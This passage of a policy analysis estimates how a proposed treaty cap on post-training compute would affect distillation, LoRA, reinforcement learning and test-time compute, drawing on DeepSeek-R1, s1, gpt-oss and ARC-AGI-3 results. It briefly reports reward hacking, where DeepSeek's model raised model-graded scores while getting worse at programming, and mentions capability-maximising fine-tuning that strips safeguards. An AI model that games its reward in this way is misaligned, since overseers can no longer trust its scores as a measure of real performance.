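| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 804,745 | 1.7–2.5 × 10^21 | 1.7–2.5% | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

Scores in the AIME column can vary widely between runs, because each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports that, over many runs, one of the distilled R1 models scored from 60% to 80% on AIME 2024 and from 43% to 70% on AIME 2025. Muennighoff and colleagues list two scores for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME 2024, 72.6% in their main comparison and 58.3% in an appendix. DeepSeek averages 64 attempts at each problem, which makes its figures steadier. The rise on MATH500 is also much less likely to be luck, because it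 is equivalent to more than 40 extra correct answers.

The student models learned more than the length and format of their examples. A week after releasing s1, its developers replaced Gemini's solutions to the same 1,000 questions with DeepSeek-R1's and repeated the training. The score rose from 50.0% to 56.7% on AIME 2024 and from 26.7% to 50.0% on the 2025 exam. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, trained on 800 times as many examples, scored 49.6% on the 2025 exam. The scores are too noisy to prove that the extra examples were useless, and the model trained on more data may still be better at other tasks. But on this kind of problem, switching to a better teacher seems to have helped at least as much as adding data.

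### What the student's compute total leaves out

Training a distilled model takes little compute because the teacher has already searched for solutions that work, and the student can copy those without repeating the failed attempts. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, a post by Thinking Machines, an AI company that offers fine-tuning, common forms of reinforcement learning yield about one bit of information per attempt, however long the attempt is. In supervised fine-tuning, a model can learn something from every token, so when attempts are thousands of tokens long, it absorbs roughly a thousand times as much information per token as in reinforcement learning.

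Reinforcement learning raised the AIME 2024 score of DeepSeek's own base model from 15.6% to 77.9%, using 101,000 chip-hours. Fine-tuning the same base model on a few thousand edited solutions from the resulting model was enough to reach 59.0%.

The 32-billion-parameter student's 1.7 to 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP is less than 0.1% of the compute DeepSeek used to pre-train the teacher's base, DeepSeek-V3. The student's figure excludes 147,000 chip-hours of later work on the teacher and the compute used to generate the examples. The teacher uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so generating the 4.1 billion tokens of reasoning that DeepSeek kept would take about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and the discarded attempts would add to that. Generating examples is inference, so it falls outside MIRI's limits on training.

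For s1, the uncounted compute may be larger than the counted compute. Gemini generated about 210 million tokens of reasoning for the original pool of questions. Google hasn't published the model's size, but if it used only as many parameters per token as the student, generating those tokens would have taken 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP, three times the compute used to train the student. Selecting the best 1,000 examples also required running other models to attempt and grade the questions, plus several trial training runs.

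Counting all of this compute toward one student would be misleading, because DeepSeek would have built R1 anyway and the same examples served six students, as well as anyone else who used R1's published solutions. The accounting rules need to specify how much of a teacher's compute a regulator should count. But the compute already spent on the teacher is irrelevant to someone who wants a capable model under a compute limit, because they need only access to the teacher's answers and enough compute to train a student on them.

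In these experiments, no student outperformed its teacher. On AIME 2024, s1 scored 56.7% with extra thinking time, against 60.0% for Gemini, and DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6%, against 79.8% for R1. If a treaty stopped developers from building stronger teachers, distillation alone would probably let other models catch up with the best existing ones but not surpass them. That would still matter for MIRI's plan, because many more people would have models near the frontier.

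### LoRA saves memory more than compute

People with few chips often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones alone. A model stores its parameters in large grids of numbers called matrices. LoRA replaces each matrix W with

W′ = W + γBA

where B and A are much thinner matrices and γ is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million parameters. B could then be 4,096 by 16 and A 16 by 4,096, which makes 131,072 parameters in total, less than 1% of the original.

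Training 1% of the parameters doesn't take 1% of the compute. Freezing W saves only the two FLOP per parameter, out of six, that go into calculating its adjustments. Thinking Machines counts the multiply-and-add steps for one token passing through a matrix with N rows and columns, where R is the width of the thin matrices:

- full fine-tuning takes 3N² steps;
- LoRA takes 2N² + 6NR steps.

With N = 4,096 and R = 16, LoRA takes 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning. That would reduce s1's training from 4.5 × 10^18 to about 3 × 10^18 FLOP. The treaty's limit would allow a 70-billion-parameter model to be trained on about 360 billion tokens instead of 240 billion.

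The savings in memory are much larger. In full fine-tuning, the chips store several extra numbers for every parameter to keep track of the adjustments, often at higher precision than the parameter itself. Thinking Machines estimates that full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the model. LoRA takes only slightly more hardware than running the model. So LoRA weakens the treaty's limit on unmonitored clusters more than its limit on FLOP, because developers can fine-tune a larger model on the 16 H100s that anyone may use.

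How far LoRA falls short of full fine-tuning depends on the amount of data. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets when applied to all layers of the model, but fell behind when the dataset held more information than the added parameters could store. According to Fireworks AI's *three tests to run before you switch from LoRa to FullFT*, Biderman and colleagues reported in 2024 that LoRA does worse on demanding subjects such as code and maths but preserves more of the base model's other abilities. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) compared the matrices changed by each method and found very different structures, so models with equal test scores aren't necessarily equivalent in every respect.

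### Hazardous fields

Maths scores are weak evidence of whether modifying a model with little compute makes it dangerous. OpenAI tested this more directly on gpt-oss-120B in 2025, before publishing the model's parameters. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity, mainly with reinforcement learning. The study assumed a skilled attacker who couldn't build such a model from scratch but could spend at least a million dollars on chip time. At MIRI's price, a million dollars would buy 10^24 FLOP, ten times the treaty's limit. The paper doesn't report how much compute OpenAI itself used, so it can't show what 10^23 FLOP would achieve.

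The model's scores rose substantially on many biology tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer and partly because it had become more capable. It still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3, a stronger, closed OpenAI model, on one internal test and lower on the others. On an outside organisation's tests, the two scored about the same.

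The training made almost no difference in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and the model failed every simulated network attack unless it received hints. Fine-tuning on successful solutions from a precursor of o3 didn't help either. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that neither version reached the company's "High" level of risk, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

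Copying a stronger model worked very well for s1 but not at all for gpt-oss, which Wallace and colleagues point out had already been trained extensively in using tools and carrying out long tasks. Its remaining failures were general, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach, and more practice at security puzzles didn't fix them. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, by contrast, had seen plenty of maths in pre-training but hadn't yet learned to use it in long chains of reasoning. Fine-tuning with little compute probably adds most where a model has an ability that its developer hasn't yet brought out. As developers do more of this work before release, others may have less left to gain with little compute, though they will also be starting from a stronger model.

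The study also bears on the difference between ability and knowledge. OpenAI had removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's pre-training data, and the researchers acknowledge that training the model on such material might have achieved more than their method did. They doubt it would have brought a quick gain, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a comparable model for which OpenAI hadn't reduced the biology data in the same way.

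These findings are reassuring, but they cover only one model from 2025, and OpenAI was judging its own product. The researchers say they used a small training dataset and simple tools, so a determined attacker might do better. They also expect that even small open-weight models could reach the "High" level if progress continues at a similar pace. Besides adding ability, fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards a developer has built into a model.

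### Where the cheap gains run out

The gains so far are narrow, and the training data resembled the tests. The pool of questions for s1 included 890 AIME problems from 1983 to 2021, so the 2024 exam tested the model on a familiar type of problem. On GPQA Diamond, which covers physics, chemistry and biology, s1 gained less than 8 percentage points, a third of its gain on AIME. A company that wanted a model to negotiate contracts or run experiments couldn't assume that 1,000 examples would produce a similar jump.

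Some of the test questions may also have been in the training data. Muennighoff and colleagues removed any example that shared a sequence of eight words or word-pieces with a test question, and DeepSeek did the same with sequences of ten. DeepSeek acknowledges that this doesn't catch reworded questions, and that tests published before 2024 may be affected. The 2025 AIME is a better check because it took place after s1's release. s1 scored 23 points lower on it than on the 2024 exam. DeepSeek-R1 scored 10 points lower, which suggests that the 2025 exam was harder, but not by enough to explain all of s1's drop.

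Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at things outside the examples. Researchers call this forgetting. It happens because the software adjusts parameters that the model also uses for other tasks, and the loss doesn't penalize losing an ability that doesn't appear in the data. To counter this, developers can mix in examples of other tasks, as DeepSeek did with its 200,000, which takes more data and compute.

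The strength of the base model also sets a limit. DeepSeek's students all trained on the same examples, but the larger ones did better on the 2025 exam. The score for the smallest model in the table comes from an independent test in *Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?* (2026), and the others come from the comparison by Muennighoff and colleagues.

| Student | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^23 | AIME 2025 |
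|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4–6 × 10^20 | 0.4–0.6% | 34% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.7–1.1 × 10^21 | 0.7–1.1% | 48% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 1.7–2.5 × 10^21 | 1.7–2.5% | 50% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 3.6–5.4 × 10^21 | 3.6–5.4% | 56% |

The pattern is only rough, because the students differ in more than size. But it is consistent with other work. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* warns that a model may imitate the look of an expert's solution, or memorise it, without learning to find such solutions itself. The risk is greatest for small models, which can't easily reproduce the expert's reasoning.

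The modifications in this section therefore depend mostly on which base models and teacher models people can get. Lowering the treaty's limit from 10^23 to 10^22 FLOP wouldn't have prevented any of the s1 or R1 distillation runs. Stopping s1 would require a limit more than 20,000 times lower than MIRI's, which would also forbid most of the ordinary fine-tuning that MIRI wants to allow.

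## Reinforcement learning: post-training that uses much more compute

DeepSeek-R1 gained the abilities it passed on to its student models mainly through reinforcement learning, which took far more compute than fine-tuning any of them. That training probably stayed under MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP. But AI companies have since scaled up reinforcement learning so quickly that their largest runs would probably exceed the limit many times over.

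### One cycle of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a program can check the result, such as a maths problem with a known answer or a coding problem with test cases. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first of its reasoning models, directly from the pre-trained version of DeepSeek-V3. Each cycle went as follows:

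1. The model wrote 16 answers to the same question, choosing its tokens partly at random so that the answers differed.
2. A program scored each answer for correctness and for keeping to the required format.
3. The software compared each score with the average for the group.
4. Training adjusted the parameters to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The comparison in the third step gives each answer a number called its advantage:

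advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, and the other 12 score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update then raises the probability of every token in the right answers, including any false starts they contain. Over many questions, habits that tend to lead to right answers become more common. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

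DeepSeek's software also limited how much an update could gain from changing a token's probability, and penalised the model for diverging from a reference copy of itself. An older method trains a second model, usually of similar size, to predict the scores. DeepSeek used the group average instead, which avoided that extra compute.

Each update to R1-Zero used 512 of the model's own answers, 16 for each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 updates, it learned from about 5.3 million answers.

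### Why generating the answers takes so much chip-time

For a model with N active parameters, generating an answer takes about 2N FLOP per token. Running the reference copy on the answer takes another 2N, and training on it takes the usual 6N, so by this count generation accounts for only a fifth of the operations.

In reinforcement learning, generating answers takes a larger share of the time than training on them. Training can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once, but a model has to write them one after another because each token depends on those before it. Writing them this way leaves many of the chips' arithmetic units idle. *R and D vs training compute*, by the AI research group Epoch AI, therefore assumes a utilisation of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, compared with 15% to 35% for pre-training.

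The longest answers can also delay training. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero in 650 rounds, each of which generated 8,192 answers, enough for 16 updates. The whole run took 198 hours, or about 18 minutes per round. For most of the run, answers could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and DeepSeek later doubled that limit. A single answer of 32,768 tokens would take 11 minutes at 50 tokens a second, the speed at which DeepSeek served R1 to customers in early 2025. DeepSeek may have generated text faster during training, but a round still couldn't finish until its longest answer did.

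Developers also generate answers that they never train on. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, drop every question on which all the answers get the same score, since the model learns nothing from them. If a developer had to drop two-thirds of the answers, it would generate three tokens for each one it trained on, and generation would take 6N FLOP per token used in training, as much as the training itself. A later section on accounting rules covers whether a limit counts that generation as part of the training.

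### DeepSeek-R1 and the limit of 10^23

DeepSeek published its chip-hours in September 2025, in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The company used H800s, a version of the H100 made for export to China, and assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero (512 chips, 198 hours) | 101,000 | $202,000 |
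| Creating data for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 (512 chips, about 80 hours) | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

An H800 can perform 9.89 × 10^14 16-bit operations a second, so the 147,000 hours would come to 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP at full speed. At 20% to 40% utilisation, which would be good even for pre-training, the total is 1.0 to 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, just above MIRI's limit. At Epoch's figure of 5% to 20% utilisation for reinforcement learning, the total is 2.6 × 10^22 to 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP, just below the limit.

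A count of the tokens gives a much lower figure. DeepSeek didn't state the average length of R1-Zero's answers, but 4,000 to 8,000 tokens is a reasonable range. With 37 billion active parameters and 10 FLOP per parameter per token, 5.3 million answers of 8,000 tokens take:

(5.3 × 10^6) × 8,000 × 10 × (37 × 10^9) ≈ 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP

Answers half as long would take half as much compute. If every answer had reached the maximum length, the total would be only 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP. This formula leaves out attention, which matters more for DeepSeek-V3 than for most models. In early 2025, Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* estimated that attention roughly doubled the compute needed to generate answers at the lengths R1-Zero used, which would raise the total by about a fifth.

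Outside estimates made before DeepSeek published these details were much higher. The table compares them.

| Basis of the estimate | R1-Zero alone (FLOP) | All recorded stages (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, using DeepSeek's published settings | 0.8–1.6 × 10^22 | Not enough detail |
| Chip-hours at 5–20% utilisation | 1.8–7.2 × 10^22 | 0.26–1.0 × 10^23 |
| Chip-hours at 20–40% utilisation | 0.7–1.4 × 10^23 | 1.0–2.1 × 10^23 |
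| Epoch's estimate from early 2025 | 6.1 × 10^23 | Not calculated in FLOP |

Most of the spread comes from Epoch's assumption about how many answers DeepSeek used per update. Epoch didn't know the number, so it took the settings from an earlier DeepSeek paper, which used 1,024 questions with 64 answers each, or 65,536 answers. That is 128 times the actual number, and Epoch named this at the time as its biggest source of uncertainty. With the actual number, Epoch's formula gives 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP for the 8,000 updates it assumed, close to the estimate from the token count above.

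MIRI gives R1's total training compute as about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which probably includes Epoch's early overestimate for R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP before rounding, and adding Epoch's estimate brings the total to 3.9 × 10^24, which matches MIRI's figure. Subtracting MIRI's figure for DeepSeek-V3, about 3 × 10^24, from its figure for R1 gives 10^24 FLOP for R1's post-training, or ten times the limit, which is therefore probably too high.

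R1-Zero's training most likely took between 10^22 and a few times 10^22 FLOP, which DeepSeek could have done legally under MIRI's draft if it had approval. But inspectors who had only the chip-hours and assumed 40% utilisation would conclude that R1-Zero alone broke the limit.

The final R1 model doesn't contain R1-Zero's parameters. DeepSeek started again from the pre-trained model, fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples and gave it a first round of reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to write most of the 800,000 examples described in the previous section. Then it returned to the pre-trained model, fine-tuned it on those examples and finished with 1,700 updates of reinforcement learning. On the same assumptions as before, those last two steps take only about 5 × 10^21 FLOP. The earlier post-training affected R1 only through its training data, so a rule that counted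 only the post-training compute applied to the final model's parameters would put R1 below even the threshold for approval.

The draft's limit on unmonitored chips would have been harder to get around. Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could use outside a monitored facility, would need about nine months to match R1-Zero's chip-hours and more than a year to match those of all the stages. They also don't have enough memory to hold DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters at 16-bit precision, let alone train them.

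### What DeepSeek got for the compute

R1-Zero scored 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, or 86.7% when it answered each problem 16 times and its most common answer was counted. But the starting score of 15.6% came from a model that had only been pre-trained, which did poorly because it hadn't been trained to answer questions. A fairer baseline is the released version of DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek had already fine-tuned and trained with some reinforcement learning.

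| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese maths olympiad) | 43.2% | 78.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2% | 65.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 24.9% | 30.1% |
| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 86.1% | 83.3% |

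The big gains from reinforcement learning are in maths and short programming problems, where a program can check thousands of answers quickly. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each check took too long, and its software engineering score rose by only 7 points. R1-Zero, which trained only on problems with checkable answers, scored 46.6% on IF-Eval, a test of instruction following. It scored 24.7% on a test of open-ended questions, where R1 later scored 87.6%.

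Extra compute doesn't help much without a reliable way to score the model's answers. DeepSeek used another model to score R1's general helpfulness, and included those scores in only the last 400 of R1's 1,700 final updates. When DeepSeek trained for longer on scores of this kind, they kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests. Researchers call this reward hacking, where a model finds ways to raise its score without doing the task better. A developer who wanted to use 10^23 FLOP to teach a model to negotiate would need to solve this problem first.

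### How quickly companies have scaled it up

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took less than 4% of the chip-hours used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. The share was probably similarly small for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes on AI governance, puts the total training compute for early reasoning models at about 1.01 times that of their base models. His *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) also gives roughly 10^25 FLOP for the pre-training behind OpenAI's o3. One per cent of that is 10^23 FLOP, so the first generation of this training used about as much compute as MIRI's draft would later set as its limit.

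Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pre-training. This is the company's own claim, and the chart doesn't establish how many FLOP were used. In October 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hadn't reached that point but were probably close.

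The shift was large enough to interrupt the growth of total training compute. Epoch AI estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* (2025) that OpenAI's final training run for GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5's because the company focused on post-training. Epoch expected the total to grow again once OpenAI learned to use more compute productively in post-training. These are outside estimates, since OpenAI doesn't publish the figures.

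Evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion but is weaker. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (Digital Applied, 2026), a consultancy's blog post, reports that the coding-software company Cursor said it had used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pre-training the base model. Cursor had scaled up the reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same base model. The post concludes that post-training now exceeds pre-training at frontier companies generally, which is a lot to infer from one company's disclosure. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an industry analysis, also describes the leading labs as focused on scaling reinforcement learning. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Scale AI, which supplies training data, says that most of its work is now on reinforcement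 learning, but it has an interest in saying so.

Despite these doubts, the trend toward more post-training compute matters for a fixed limit. If o3's reinforcement learning used about a tenth as much compute as its pre-training, it took around 10^24 FLOP, ten times the limit. A developer whose reinforcement learning matched 10^25 FLOP of pre-training would exceed the limit a hundredfold.

### What more compute adds

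Researchers had no good way to predict the results of larger reinforcement-learning runs until Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours to study them. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems, and tested it on 1,000 similar problems that they had kept out of the training. The share of correct answers followed an S-shaped curve:

gain = (A − R₀) × 1 ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

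R₀ is the starting score, A is the highest score that the method can approach, and C is the compute used. C_mid is the compute that produces half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. B was about 2 for the researchers' best method. At that value, the model would have 80% of the possible gain at twice C_mid, 94% at four times C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid, so the increase from four to ten times would add only about 5% of the possible gain.

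The researchers checked the formula by fitting it to the first half of a run and predicting the rest. In their largest run, they used the first 50,000 chip-hours to forecast the result at 100,000, and the forecast was close. A developer could use the same approach to estimate, before reaching a legal limit, how much performance it would lose by stopping there.

The ceiling isn't fixed, however, and someone working under a cap could use several methods to raise it. The researchers raised it from 52% to 61% by doing the calculations in the model's final layer at higher precision, which corrected small mismatches between the software that generated answers and the software that trained on them. Letting the model write longer answers also raised the ceiling, as did using a better base model. A mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters passed the 8-billion-parameter model's final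 score with a sixth of the compute.

Ord reaches a more pessimistic conclusion from charts that OpenAI published for o1 and o3. A model's score on the AIME typically rises from about 20% to 80% when it gets 100 times as much compute for thinking. OpenAI needed about 10,000 times as much training compute to get the same improvement from reinforcement learning. As a rule of thumb, Ord says that ten times as much reinforcement learning improves performance about as much as three times as much thinking. He estimates that matching a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

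One reason is that each attempt yields only about one bit of information. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord calculates that a model writing more than 10,000 tokens per attempt gains less than 0.0001 bits per token.

Scaling up reinforcement learning tenfold from 1% of pre-training compute adds only 9% to total training compute. Once it equals pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by almost ten. Ord therefore expected the gains that need little extra compute to end soon after GPT-5.

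Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) agrees with Ord that extra thinking is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already do, but points out that he had very little data on reinforcement learning and that developers have probably become much more efficient at it since o1 and o3. It also argues that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks they couldn't do before, however long they thought.

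The two sets of results are closer than they look. On Khatri and colleagues' curve, a model goes from 20% to 80% of its possible gain with only four times the compute, but that curve describes one model trained on one fixed set of problems. OpenAI was probably adding new problems and improving its methods, and each change would have started a new curve. Ord thinks his straight lines are the middle of a larger S-curve.

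Ord's figures are discouraging for a cap. If they hold, a developer limited to 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning who wanted to use 10^24 could make up the difference by letting the model think about three times as long. Making up for a run of 10^27 would take about 100 times as much thinking, which is expensive but doesn't count as training. A cap would do more to limit performance on the tasks in Epoch's objection, where longer thinking can't substitute for training.

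### Whether it creates ability or draws it out

Researchers disagree about how many such tasks there are. Some think reinforcement learning only makes a model better at using what it learned in pre-training. Guo and colleagues lean towards this view when they write that pre-trained models "inherently have substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks". DeepSeek-V3's pre-training data contained a lot of maths and code, so the model could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. It may also have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models, because some web pages in the data contained answers those models had generated.

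The way the training cycle works supports this view. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, a group of 16 answers has a 1.6% chance of containing a right one, and the model learns nothing from the other groups. If it never solves the problem, the training can't start. Epoch gives the same reason for thinking that most of the difficulty in making R1 was getting a strong base model.

In 2025, Yue and colleagues compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models, giving each many attempts at every problem. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but with a hundred or more attempts, the base models caught up and often solved more of the problems. This suggests that the training made good solutions more frequent without adding new ones, and it may have reduced the variety of the models' answers.

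ProRL's developers answered that most runs had been too short to show anything new. In their experiment, as Khatri and colleagues describe it, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 updates and 16,000 chip-hours. The model found solution strategies that the base model hadn't shown, and it rivalled larger models on some tests. Keeping the training stable for that long required several techniques. The result may not carry over to frontier models, because it comes from one small model, and small models have more room to improve.

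R1-Zero's development fits either view. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common in its answers during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after 8,000. The habit of stopping to reconsider developed late, but the model's earlier training data surely contained many examples of people doing this.

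Part of the disagreement may come from measuring ability by whole solutions rather than individual steps. Suppose a task has ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It completes the task about once in 1,000 tries. If training raises its success at each step to 90%, it completes the task 35% of the time. The model could already do each step some of the time, but users would see a new ability. The base model could also complete the task given 1,000 attempts, but that would only help someone who could check all the results. This is feasible for a maths problem with a known answer, but not for a long laboratory procedure, where every failed attempt takes time and materials.

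If reinforcement learning only draws out ability the base model already has, a cap on it gives little protection once a strong base model is public. Others could draw out the same ability with distillation or repeated attempts, so regulators would do better to control which base models people can get. If reinforcement learning creates new ability, a cap has a clearer purpose, because training could take an existing model past the frontier. None of the distilled students in the previous section outperformed their teachers, but reinforcement learning doesn't need a teacher.

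ProRL complicates this second argument. Even if its 16,000 chip-hours had been on H100s running at full speed, they would come to only 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP. If that was enough to create new abilities in a small model, then new abilities can appear below the cap. The cap would then restrict how far reinforcement learning could develop such abilities, especially in large models, where each token takes more compute.

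### Which runs the limit would stop

The table compares the compute used by the runs in this section, including both generation and training, with the limit. The estimates for the runs by Khatri and colleagues use a peak speed of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s for NVIDIA's GB200 chips and a utilisation of 5% to 20%. The last two rows assume 10^25 FLOP of pre-training.

| Run | Reinforcement learning (FLOP) | Under MIRI's draft |
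|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 1.5 billion parameters | Below 5.7 × 10^22 | Permitted, perhaps with approval |
| Khatri and colleagues, a 16,000-hour run | 0.7–2.9 × 10^22 | Permitted, probably with approval |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Probably 1–5 × 10^22 | Permitted with approval |
| Khatri and colleagues, the 100,000-hour run | 0.5–1.8 × 10^23 | Close to the limit |
| A run at a tenth of pre-training (o3, on Ord's illustration) | about 10^24 | Prohibited |
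| A run equal to pre-training (xAI's claim for Grok 4) | about 10^25 | Prohibited |

The limit would therefore stop the reinforcement learning that the largest companies now seem to do, even if estimates of its compute are well off. Composer 1.5 would almost certainly be illegal too, since few useful base models take less than 10^23 FLOP to pre-train. Most academic work would remain legal, as would a training run like R1-Zero's.

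But a training run like R1-Zero's could start from a much better model than DeepSeek-V3. Training compute depends on the number of active parameters and tokens, so 10,400 updates to the better model would take the same compute if it also had 37 billion active parameters and its answers were as long. Khatri and colleagues' results suggest that the better model would also reach a higher final score.

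## Gains that a limit on training compute does not count

A developer who has used all 10^23 FLOP that MIRI's draft treaty allows for post-training can still get better results from the model by letting it reason for longer, having it try each problem many times, putting better software around it or merging it with other models. Better training methods and data also increase what the next 10^23 FLOP can achieve. These changes add little or nothing to the total that the treaty limits.

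### More computation at the time of use

The draft's limits do not count the computation used to run a model, because running a model does not change its parameters. Users can use that computation to produce one long answer, which improved s1's AIME score, or to make many attempts, which improved R1-Zero's.

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is:

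1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. The user still has to find the right answer among the wrong ones. For code, a program can run tests. For maths, a majority vote works if the right answer is the most common one. Otherwise, a developer can train a second model, called a verifier, to judge the answers.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that Cobbe and colleagues used in 2021 for maths word problems. They trained a verifier on 100 attempts at each of 7,500 problems, which took about 0.05% as much compute as the model's original training. The model then generated 100 solutions to each new problem, and the verifier selected one. With the verifier, a model with 6 billion parameters outperformed a fine-tuned model with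 175 billion, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, but each answer took about 200 times as much computation.

In AlphaCode, a 2022 system for programming contests, more computation per problem also made up for less training. A version with 300 million parameters that generated a million candidate programs per problem outperformed a version with 9 billion parameters that generated a thousand. The larger version took about 100 times as much compute to train. If the programs were equally long, the smaller version used about 33 times as much computation per problem.

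Even these multiples use little compute, because they start from a small base. A hundred attempts of 10,000 tokens each on a 70-billion-parameter model take 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP, or about 24 minutes on one H100 at 10% utilisation. That is just over a millionth of the limit on post-training.

More recent measurements come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for OpenAI's flagship model, released in September 2026, at six settings for how much it reasons.

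| Reasoning setting | Score | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 |

Each step up from the low setting raised the score, but the gains shrank from 21 points to 3. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, scores typically level off like this as reasoning time increases.

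However, the settings are a poor measure of total compute. The test became cheaper from the medium setting upwards, probably because a model that reasoned more before each move wasted fewer moves. The model also did better with no reasoning than with a little, for no obvious reason. The relationship is clearer in the maths results that Ord studied, where the extra computation goes into a single answer.

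### One model, two harnesses

The scores in the table depend heavily on the harness, the software that manages a model's prompts, tools and memory. On the day ARC Prize published Astra's score of 62.7%, it also published a score of 99.9% for the same model with a different harness.

The first result used ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every company's models the same simple interface. The model selects which notes to carry from one move to the next and has to work from those. The second used the Provider Adapter harness, which relies on features OpenAI designed for its own models. This harness keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and, when the record of the game gets too long, replaces that record with a summary (compaction).

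With the second harness, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting. Its lowest score, with no reasoning at all, was still 34 points above the best result under the Standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the games that Astra solved under both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the second and finished about 3.7 times as fast.

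OpenAI had found the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages when the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and adding compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI produced these figures itself and had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra support the explanation.

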